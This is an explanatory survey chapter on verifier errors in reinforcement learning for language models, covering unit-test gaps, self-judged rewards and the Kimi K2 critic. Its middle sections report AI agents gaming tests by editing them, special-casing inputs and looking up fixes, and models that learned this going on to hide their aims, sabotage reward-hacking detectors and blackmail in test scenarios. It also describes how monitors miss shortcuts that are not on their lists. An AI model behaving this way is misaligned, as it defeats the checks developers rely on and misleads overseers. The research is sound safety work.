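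Unit tests mostly err by accepting incorrect code, because they cover only some of the ways code can fail. Zhang and colleagues took correct solutions from the benchmark DeepSWE and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. Tests can also be too strict. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

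Verifiers written by language models also tend to be too strict. Even with Zhang and colleagues' improvements, generated verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Replacing human-written tests with generated ones may therefore let fewer wrong solutions pass but reject more correct ones.

### What random errors do

If errors strike at random, reinforcement learning tolerates them well. Let *f* again be the share of failures that pass and *m* the share of successes that the verifier rejects. A correct attempt earns 1 − *m* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so the difference between them is

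1 − *m* − *f*

The errors shrink the average advantages by this factor, so 10% of each kind of error leaves them at 80% of their full size. If the policy solves a task 10% of the time, half of the rewarded attempts are wrong, just as half of the filtered examples were. In reinforcement learning, however, many more wrong attempts earn 0, and these outweigh the wrong ones that earn 1. The average advantage is +0.72 for a correct attempt and −0.08 for a wrong one, compared with +0.90 and −0.10 under a perfect verifier.

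Experiments broadly suggest that training can tolerate some wrong rewards, though how many varies between models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

### What wrong rejections teach

Real verifiers repeat their mistakes. A checker that can't parse a certain notation rejects it every time, and the policy can learn from that.

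In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the policy first stopped using the mark and then learned arithmetic almost as well as usual. Gupta and Joshi note that the policy switched to Chinese when the verifier rejected correct answers in English. Similarly, a lamp check that accepts a refund only for the first lamp on the list would teach the agent to choose the first lamp, which is harmless.

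Rejecting correct answers can still lower a model's final performance if training stops before the policy has adapted. In a study covered by the survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers were correct. Training with these errors corrected gave a final score of 54.5, compared with 51.8 without the correction.

### What wrong passes teach

A check that passes a wrong answer rewards the mistake. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted answers close to the correct number. After about 50 training steps, nearly every attempt received a reward of 1, so the advantages were almost all zero and the policy stopped improving before it had learned to calculate exactly. A check that accepted any refund from 55 to 65 dollars could have the same effect.

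The researchers also made the verifier accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and still did most sums properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The rate at which the verifier wrongly passed answers at the start of training did not predict how much accuracy would suffer. Even a rare error can ruin training if the policy learns to trigger it and doing so interferes with solving the task.

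Ordinary gaps in unit tests appear to be less harmful, at least for small models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model on 250 tasks. One was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred additional tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks.

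About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, but their share did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same faults. The share probably stayed flat because each gap in the tests let through particular mistakes on a particular task, while Egashira and colleagues' keywords worked on every problem. Larger models or longer training might turn up more general weaknesses, including ways to game the tests deliberately.

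The training reward rises whether the policy is improving or passing checks with wrong answers, so a developer can't tell which is happening from the reward alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. A developer therefore has to audit some of the accepted answers by other means.

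Zhang, Bai and colleagues did this for the state checks in τ²-bench, altering the reference solutions to 146 airline and banking tasks by leaving out a step or slightly changing a value. The verifier worked properly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it accepted at least one altered solution, and on average it caught only 53% of the altered solutions. These gaps resemble those in the unit tests, since each depends on the details of one task.

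The remaining 24 tasks are more worrying for training because one easily learned habit, doing nothing, earns full marks on 23 of them. Their reference solutions don't change the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the comparison. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on faulty checks of this kind, so the actual damage is unknown.

Szot and colleagues required every verifier to reject the starting database. That rule would remove these tasks, along with every task in which the agent should refuse a request and leave the records unchanged. To keep such tasks, a developer has to check what the agent told the customer.

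## How models game tests, and whether the habit spreads

Most of the wrong passes described so far come from faults that a policy finds by accident. A coding agent can go further, because it can read the tests, edit files and often search the web. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises the proxy reward (the score the developer computes) without making the improvement that the score is meant to measure.

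Suppose the lamp shop asks a coding agent to repair its refund function, and a test checks that one returned lamp yields 60 dollars. The agent could special-case the test by writing a function that returns 60 for a lamp and fails for everything else. It could alter the check by changing the expected value or the comparison code. Or it could exploit a gap in the specification by copying a repair that the shop's developers have already published, if nobody said that it must work out the repair itself.

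### Tests that no honest program can pass

Cheating is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a pass may be genuine. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by making the tests contradict the task. It takes short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and uses a language model to change their tests. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, and in the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results from the same input. The agent is told to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they are faulty, so an agent that obeys scores zero.

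OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on these tasks, they edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, also special-cased inputs, redefined what counts as equal, and wrote functions that gave different answers on successive calls.

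These rates depend heavily on how the developer sets up the task:

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | 92% | 1% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | o3 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 49% | 12% |

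The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for all models, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and preserved honest performance, though an agent could still read the tests and write code that special-cased them.

Later models have improved somewhat on tests of this kind. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's own results, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

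### Cheating when an honest solution exists

An agent given an impossible task can only cheat or fail, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it cheats in ordinary work. But audits of solvable tasks have also found a lot of cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites a review by the coding company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. Programmers look things up too, so whether this is cheating depends on the rules, but it means the score doesn't measure the ability to repair software.

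Cheating can also make a measurement unusable. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR normally reports a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

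A careful verifier can defeat attempts to cheat. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but no exploit earned a reward. The attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. That is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to favour an exploit once one succeeds, especially if training penalises long attempts.

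*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for a less obvious failure. Agents were given 30 programming projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, with visible tests that covered each feature separately. Hidden tests combined those features without adding new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

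Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the gap was still about 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap at the 90th percentile, a measure of the worst cases, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. In one extreme case, an agent that was asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table matching the test inputs to their expected outputs.

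Most of the gap may come from limited ability rather than deliberate gaming. An agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to make the features work together also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, which fits limited ability at least as well as gaming. The distinction matters less to a developer who trains on the visible tests, because the reward is the same in both cases.

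### No single reward for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) concludes from such failures that people can't fully state what they want from a program, so every test or judge measures only an approximation of it. Training favors whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because the approximation is wrong. A reward that works for a weak policy can therefore stop working as the policy improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding it.

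The argument compares rewards on three properties. A reward is scalable if a developer can compute it cheaply for many attempts, faithful if it captures what the user wants, and robust if it stays accurate when a policy optimises against it. According to the Qwen Team, most existing rewards have only two of these:

| Reward | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
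| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The measurements for unit tests come from reinforcement learning on software repairs. The researchers had disabled network access where a task didn't need it and removed later changes, which can reveal the fix, from the project's history. They reviewed what the agent did in each attempt. The average pass rate was 60.0%. It was 41.5% for attempts in which the agent tampered with the test machinery, and 72.3% for the 4.3% of attempts in which it retrieved a solution. These are correlations, and an agent may tamper mainly when a task is too hard for it. Still, they suggest that the precautions had removed much of the benefit of tampering but not of looking up the answer.

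The team next trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and penalised suspicious steps, such as searching for the original fix. After each training interval, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the final code passed the tests, and the percentage on which it passed without triggering the monitor:

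| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor | Clean passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 36.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 | 50.7 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 | 33.4 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

The model trained without the monitor passed more tests on every benchmark, so a developer who looked only at test results would have picked the wrong model. Late in that model's training, clean passes, those in which the monitor found no shortcut, fell sharply while the overall pass rate stayed high. The monitored model's results may look somewhat better than they are, because the same monitor shaped its training and decided which passes were clean. If a model used a shortcut that wasn't on the monitor's list, the pass would still count as clean.

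*MiMo-V2.6* describes the complementary precaution of attacking the tasks before training on them. In early experiments, the MiMo developers (2026) saw their model install a later release of a program to read the fix. They now have a separate agent look for exploits, close the holes it finds, and repeat until it finds no more. This makes the tasks safe against that agent, but a policy that becomes better at finding exploits might still exploit them.

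The rest of *The Verification Horizon* covers tasks that unit tests measure badly. For web pages, reinforcement learning worked better with a judge that operated the page in a browser than with one that read the code and looked at screenshots. The model being trained could influence the second judge by writing longer code. (Later sections cover the weaknesses of judges.) For everyday programming help, the team extracted approval and complaints from professional developers' replies and used them to train the model away from criticised behaviour. The model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified with this method, compared with 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning.

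An agent graded whole programs written from a description by inspecting them and writing its own tests. Earlier versions of this evaluator sometimes repaired the code before grading it or explained away failed tests. The final version was useful for filtering fine-tuning data. Training on the filtered examples gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of randomly selected examples. Training on all the unfiltered data, about twice as much, gave 24.8.

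These experiments support the weaker claim that unit tests alone are not enough for coding agents and that other signals can help. The stronger claim, that no fixed reward can keep working as models improve, rests mainly on the general argument and on the run that deteriorated. The team tested each reward on its own kind of task and didn't test whether combining all the rewards works better than the best single one.

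### From gaming tests to other misconduct

A policy that cheats on unit tests produces bad code. More seriously, it may also learn to misbehave where no test is involved. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

The main evidence from reinforcement learning is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model descriptions of several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents added to its training text. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its models, choosing ones where these exploits worked. As the researchers expected, the model learned to use them.

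It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers simply asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. They also asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

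The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which meant changing the prompt during training to say that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that hacking alone did not cause the wider misconduct, and that it mattered whether the model had learned to cheat with permission or against its developer's wishes.

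Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both effects with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt described ways to pass them anyway. They then measured misconduct in simulated conversations and in two office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own trading programme.

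Models that learned to hack scored higher on misconduct than models trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. This comparison separates the effect of hacking from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. Models that hacked with permission scored about the same as those that never learned to hack.

Other attempts have given less clear results. Jose and Stastny cite an outside replication that found no measurable benefit from permission. It reliably produced hacking in several open models, but wider misconduct only inconsistently. In a separate experiment, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 discovered a range of exploits through reinforcement learning without being told about them. They hacked more on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on tests of sabotage and similar misconduct stayed close to zero.

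The habit of gaming tests seems to spread more readily to new tests than to other misconduct, though this varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types of exploit. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

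### Why permission might work

Inoculation prompting asks for the behaviour that the developer wants to avoid, but only during training. *Inoculation Prompting* illustrates this with a model trained on answers that are all in Spanish and capital letters. If the training prompt says "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but mostly goes back to English once the prompt is removed. The prompt already gets the model to answer in Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. Similarly, if the prompt permits hacking, the model may learn to hack without becoming generally dishonest.

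*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) points out that even an arbitrary prompt can have an effect similar to inoculation if it appears throughout training and is absent from the test. Inoculation may therefore work simply because the model learns to show the trait when it sees the training prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how strong this dependence can be. Two small models cheated on almost every arithmetic task when the training prompt included a sentence about a loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that sentence. If the bad behaviour is still there but tied to a prompt, a similar prompt from a user might bring it back.

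This probably explains only part of the effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared prompts that asked for the bad trait with placebo prompts on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strongest prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebos. Some protection remained when the prompt was also present during the test, which would be surprising if the model had only learned to misbehave on cue.

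Researchers also disagree about why the wording matters. In a discussion of a companion project, also called *Inoculation prompting*, one team member doubted the original theory that permission keeps the model obedient. This person thought the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona". Mallen notes that general permission has worked in reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on fixed examples needed prompts that described the particular misbehaviour. A specific prompt is of limited use against exploits the developer hasn't thought of.

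Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could permit reward hacking in advance, without controlling the later prompts. They trained their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, and rated its own exploits more positively. But after reinforcement learning, it scored worse on misconduct than models that had not been trained on the documents (0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). A model's statements about hacking are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from doing it.

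### How artificial the experiments are

In all the clear cases where the habit spread, the researchers had helped the model game the tests. Anthropic's tasks were real, but its model learned about the exploits from prompts or documents. Jose and Stastny gave their model hints and tests that no correct program could pass, and they studied only one model in one environment. The experiment with GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 used no such hints and found no spread, but it also differed in its models, tasks and variety of exploits, so the lack of hints may not explain the result.

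The tests of misconduct are artificial as well. An office scenario that offers a convenient opportunity for blackmail may read like fiction, and a language model usually classifies the response as misconduct or not. Such tests can detect a change between two versions of a model, but they can't predict how often either would do harm in a real company.

The first step, in which models learn to game tests, is much less artificial. Qwen-Turbo and MiMo took shortcuts during their developers' own training, and the audits found cheating in models already on sale. It is still uncertain how often ordinary training turns this habit into something worse.

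### What this means for verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards can be hacked, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that many people assume they resist hacking because a program computes them. The program checks only the result it was written to check, and Anthropic's model learned its misconduct from rewards of this kind. A program does have advantages over a judge, since it can't be flattered and a developer can inspect its code.

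How easily an agent can game a verifier depends largely on what the agent can access. None of the lamp shop agent's tools can change the state check or reveal the expected answer, though the agent can still exploit what the check ignores. A coding agent often works on the same machine as its tests and may be able to edit them, read them or find the solution online. Running the tests afterwards in a copy of the sandbox doesn't help if the copy includes test files the agent has altered, so the grader has to supply its own.

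A policy that earns its reward through an exploit gets no practice at the actual task, even if the prompt permits the exploit. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, closing the holes in the verifier prevented the rise in misconduct too, and left honest work as the only way to earn a reward. Permission is therefore most useful as a precaution against holes the developer has not yet found.

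## Rewards from the model's own judgement

No program can decide whether a short story is good or whether a message to an annoyed customer has the right tone, so Moonshot had K2 judge its own answers to such tasks. Here K2 acts as a critic, meaning a judge that is the policy itself or a copy of it. The reward a critic gives is called a self-judged reward.

### From human ratings to self-rewarding models

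To train a chat model on matters of taste, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model to predict their choices. They freeze the reward model and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a language model made many of the comparisons by following written principles. The reward model was still separate and fixed, so it could not improve along with the model being trained.

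Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did without the separate reward model. They took Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model had written the gradings, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. Each round of training then had five steps:

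1. A fixed model writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model grades each answer three times on a five-point scale, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless their grades are equal.
5. Training makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, a method known as direct preference optimisation.

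The updated model then starts the next round as both writer and judge.

After the first round, GPT-4 rated the new version better in 55.5% of comparisons and the old one better in 11.7%, and the rest were ties. The second round brought a similar gain. The model also became a slightly better judge. Its judgements matched human preferences on 78.7% of pairs before the two rounds and 81.7% after, although neither round added new examples of grading.

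Some of the improvement may only reflect longer answers, since the average answer more than doubled in length and judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and saw the same trend as GPT-4. Mathematics hardly benefited, and the score on a set of school problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. The model wasn't the only judge, because the researchers used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training in each round. The experiment had only two self-graded rounds, so it couldn't show what happens when a model relies on its own grades for much longer.

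Grades also depend heavily on how the developer asks for them. In an early test, the same model agreed with 65.1% of human preferences when it added up points for separate qualities, but only 26.6% when it chose from a scale of quality levels. The second figure is worse than chance, probably because many answers got equal grades. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addressed the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

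### How Kimi K2's critic compares answers

K2's loop differs from this one mainly in that it feeds the critic's comparisons directly into reinforcement learning and keeps correcting the critic with tasks that have verifiable answers.

To make K2 a competent critic, Moonshot first trained it during supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, which records which of several answers is better. In reinforcement learning, the policy starts by writing several answers to each of a wide range of prompts. These answers have to differ, or the critic has little to compare. For creative writing, Moonshot began with a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, and lowered it as training went on.

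The critic ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs under three kinds of rubric. *Kimi K2* prints the first two:

| Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Core | Clarity and relevance: a brief answer that meets the request, with one definite choice if the user wants a choice |
| Core | Conversation: a natural flow, a fitting tone, follow-up questions used sparingly |
| Core | Objectivity: no flattery and no commentary on the question itself |
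| Prescriptive | The answer must not begin by praising the user or the question |
| Prescriptive | The answer must not explain why it is a good answer |
| Human-written | Criteria from Moonshot's data team for particular kinds of instruction |

The prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. A sentence such as "This response fully addresses your concerns" is easy to write and might sway a judge, so the policy could learn to add it to every response if no rule forbade it.

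Moonshot can make some of the rubrics mandatory. For the others, the critic may weigh the written criteria against preferences it learned in training. This lets it handle cases the rubrics don't cover, but it also means the rubrics don't fully determine the reward, so the critic could rank the same two answers differently a thousand training steps later.

### From a ranking to an update

Suppose a customer of the lamp shop asks whether she can still use a lamp with a cracked base, and the policy writes four answers:

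- A says that she can, as long as the lamp stands steady.
- B says that it depends on whether the crack reaches the wiring, which it can't tell, and advises her to leave the lamp unplugged until someone has checked.
- C lists ten general tips on lamp safety.
- D opens with "What a great question!" and continues like B.

The critic prefers A to all the others, B to C and D, and C to D. *Kimi K2* gives no formula for turning a ranking into rewards, so for illustration, each answer's reward here is the share of its three comparisons that it won. A, B, C and D get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

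These numbers go into the objective that K2 also used for verifiable tasks, written out here in full:

*L*(*θ*) = mean over *x* of (1/*K*) · Σᵢ [ *r*(*x*, *y*ᵢ) − *r̄*(*x*) − *τ* · log( *π*new(*y*ᵢ | *x*) / *π*old(*y*ᵢ | *x*) ) ]²

Some of the symbols are new:

- *L*(*θ*) is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, and *θ* stands for the parameters of the policy.
- *x* is a prompt, and the mean runs over all prompts in the training set.
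- *K* is the number of answers to each prompt, and *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th of them. The sum Σᵢ runs over all *K*.
The rest matches the shorter formula near the beginning. *r* and *r̄* are an answer's reward and the mean reward of its group, *π*old and *π*new are the answer's probabilities before and after the update, and *τ* is the constant written there as *c*. With *τ* = 0.5, training pushes the probability of each answer towards its old value multiplied by the factor exp((*r* − *r̄*)/*τ*):

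| Answer | Wins | Reward | Reward minus mean | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 2.72 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.17 | 1.40 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.72 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.37 |

D contains the same advice as B, but its first sentence costs it two places.

With this conversion, the mean reward is 0.5 for every prompt, however good or bad the answers are. A strict ranking always places one answer first, so every prompt provides a training signal, whereas a verifier that fails every attempt provides none. This holds even when all the answers are poor or the differences between them are too small to matter.

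Moonshot also added a term to the objective that trains the model to imitate a set of hand-selected examples. This term is meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier and from overfitting to the reinforcement learning tasks.

### Why the objective uses the mean reward

Subtracting the mean centres the rewards, but it also replaces a quantity that is hard to estimate. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, trace the objective back to a standard goal. The new policy should earn a high expected reward without moving far from the old one. To express this, they subtract *τ* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from the expected reward. The policy that maximises the result is

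*π*new(*y* | *x*) = *π*old(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*τ*) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) is the average of exp(*r*/*τ*) over all the answers that the old policy might give. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by *τ* gives

*τ* · log( *π*new(*y* | *x*) / *π*old(*y* | *x*) ) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *τ* · log *Z*(*x*)

K2's objective has the same form, with the mean reward in place of *τ* · log *Z*. The two are nearly equal when *τ* is large. When *τ* is small, a few samples give a very unreliable estimate of *Z*. With *τ* = 0.1, a success adds about 22,000 to the sum that is averaged to estimate *Z*, and a failure adds 1. In a group of eight attempts, a single success raises the estimate of *τ* · log *Z* from 0 to 0.79, but raises the mean reward only from 0 to 0.125.

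The substitution also changes the policy's objective. Xu and colleagues prove that it amounts to an extra penalty on large changes in probability, which makes the updates smaller when the mean reward is low. For example, if the old policy succeeds 10% of the time and *τ* is 0.1, the original solution would raise the success rate above 99.9% in one update, while their formula for K2's objective gives about 75%. In their experiments on mathematics, training with this objective was more stable and gave better results than GRPO, a widely used alternative.

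This caution may help less with a self-judged reward. If the rewards are win shares, their mean never falls below 0.5, so the objective can't become more cautious on prompts that the policy handles badly.

Moonshot later revised the method for K2's successor. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), training now works token by token and ignores the reward for any token whose probability has moved outside a set range. The company found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

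### Correcting the critic with verifiable tasks

As the policy improves, the critic has to distinguish between increasingly good answers. Moonshot therefore kept training the critic during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest attempts at tasks that a verifier can check. *Kimi K2* does not describe the training examples in detail. A simple example could be a pair of attempts at a mathematics problem, only one of which the verifier accepted, with the critic trained to prefer the accepted attempt.

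Moonshot expects the critic's improvement to carry over to tasks that no verifier can check. Some of it plausibly does, since a critic that learns to notice a false step in a proof may also notice a contradiction in an essay. How mathematics would teach it to recognise an unfunny joke is less clear. The results of Yuan and colleagues are mixed. Their model became a better judge just by practising answers, so answering and judging seem to be connected, but practice on everyday requests did little to improve its mathematics. Moonshot published no measurements of its critic's accuracy on open-ended tasks, with or without the correction.

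K2 did well on such tasks. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a test scored by language models, it had a win rate of 85.0%, and the next best model that Moonshot tested had 72.8%. In July 2025, after more than 3,000 blind votes by people on the LMSYS Arena website, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models. The human votes matter because a model trained to satisfy one language model might simply be good at satisfying others. Neither result shows how much the self-judged reward helped, because Moonshot did not report results for a version of K2 trained without it.

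### A preference for confident answers

In the lamp example, the critic was wrong to choose A over B. A cracked base can expose live wiring, so A could get someone hurt, and B's uncertainty was justified.

*Kimi K2* acknowledges in an appendix that its rubrics may encourage this kind of mistake. It says the prescriptive rules forbid disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the rubrics reward direct answers when a user asks for a recommendation, so the model "may occasionally overstate certainty". The two prescriptive rules printed in the appendix don't mention hedging, so the critic presumably worked from a longer list.

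Such rules exist because, if the critic favors disclaimers, the policy will learn to attach one to every answer, making them uninformative to the user. But a ban on hedging also affects useful warnings, such as B's "I can't tell", which was the most important part of its answer.

The separate judge that checked K2's answers for unsupported claims may have limited the problem in tasks with documents or tool results. It would not help with the lamp question, which comes with no text to check the answer against. Moonshot gives no figures for how often K2 is overconfident, but suggests that future rubrics handle uncertainty in more detail.

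### Judged rewards for tool use

K2 learned by imitating its judged tool dialogues. More recent recipes extend judged rewards to tool use, though the judge is often a different model from the policy.

K2.5 was trained with rule-based rewards on tasks that have a verifiable solution. Moonshot also uses judges that evaluate each attempt in detail, which it calls generative reward models. They score chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce files on qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the look of the result. In the lamp shop, a state check would confirm that the agent refunded 60 dollars, and the judge would then score a courteous agent higher than a rude one. The judge's scores also make groups useful for training when every attempt passes the state check, since the verifier alone provides no signal there.

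If the developer simply adds the judge's score to the score from the check, an agent that never issued the refund can make up for it by being polite. Adding the judge's score only when an attempt passes the check prevents this.

*Kimi K2.5* also describes using several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, to make reward hacking harder. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) helps explain this precaution by treating a single rubric as one guess at what people want, and a policy that hacks the rubric as overfitted to that guess.

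Many of these rewards have the same basic form. The judge gives each rubric item a score *s* between 0 and 1, each item has a weight *w*, and the reward is the weighted average:

*r* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

*Dr.Credit* (2026) gives this formula for agents that research a question on the web. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains similar agents with a judge that receives one criterion at a time and scores it from 0 to 4.

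*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* applies a judged reward to simulated customer service and similar work. Its reward has three parts. *F* is 0 if the agent did something forbidden and 1 otherwise, *S* is the share of subgoals it completed, and *Q* is the share of necessary questions it asked the user:

*R* = *F* · (*S* + *Q*) / 2

For the lamp refund, the subgoals could be to find the order, refund 60 dollars and report a refund that really happened. The necessary questions would be about the email address and the damage. If the judge makes no mistakes, its rewards differ from those of a state check as follows:

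| What the agent does | State check | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Asks both questions, refunds 60 dollars and reports it | 1 | 1 |
| Does the same without asking about the damage | 1 | 0.75 |
| Asks both questions and announces a refund but never issues it | 0 | 0.67 |
| Refunds 120 dollars without approval | 0 | 0 |

The judged reward reflects the fact that the second agent guessed, but it also gives the third agent two thirds of the full reward for a task it failed and lied about. If the other attempts in the group average less than that, training will make the lie more likely.

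The researchers generated 15,096 tasks and derived the subgoals from successful work by a stronger model, so that the judge would check for concrete steps rather than form a general impression. They used language models to simulate both the user and the tools. The tool simulator received a list of earlier calls and results for the task and reused a result when a call was repeated. Otherwise, two attempts could make identical calls and earn different rewards by chance.

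They trained Qwen3-8B on these tasks together with about 4,000 mathematics and search problems, using the somewhat larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. The last column is the average over BFCL's multi-turn items, and the other three are the domains of τ²-bench:

| Training | Airline | Telecom | Retail | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
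| With tool tasks that state everything at the start | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| With tool tasks that hide information from the agent | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Both benchmarks compare final states, so the model learned more than how to get high scores from its judge. In the third row, tool tasks with a judged reward added almost nothing when the agent had no need to ask questions, because even a good reward can't teach a skill that the tasks don't require. The comparison does not include a version with a different reward, so the judge's own contribution is unknown.

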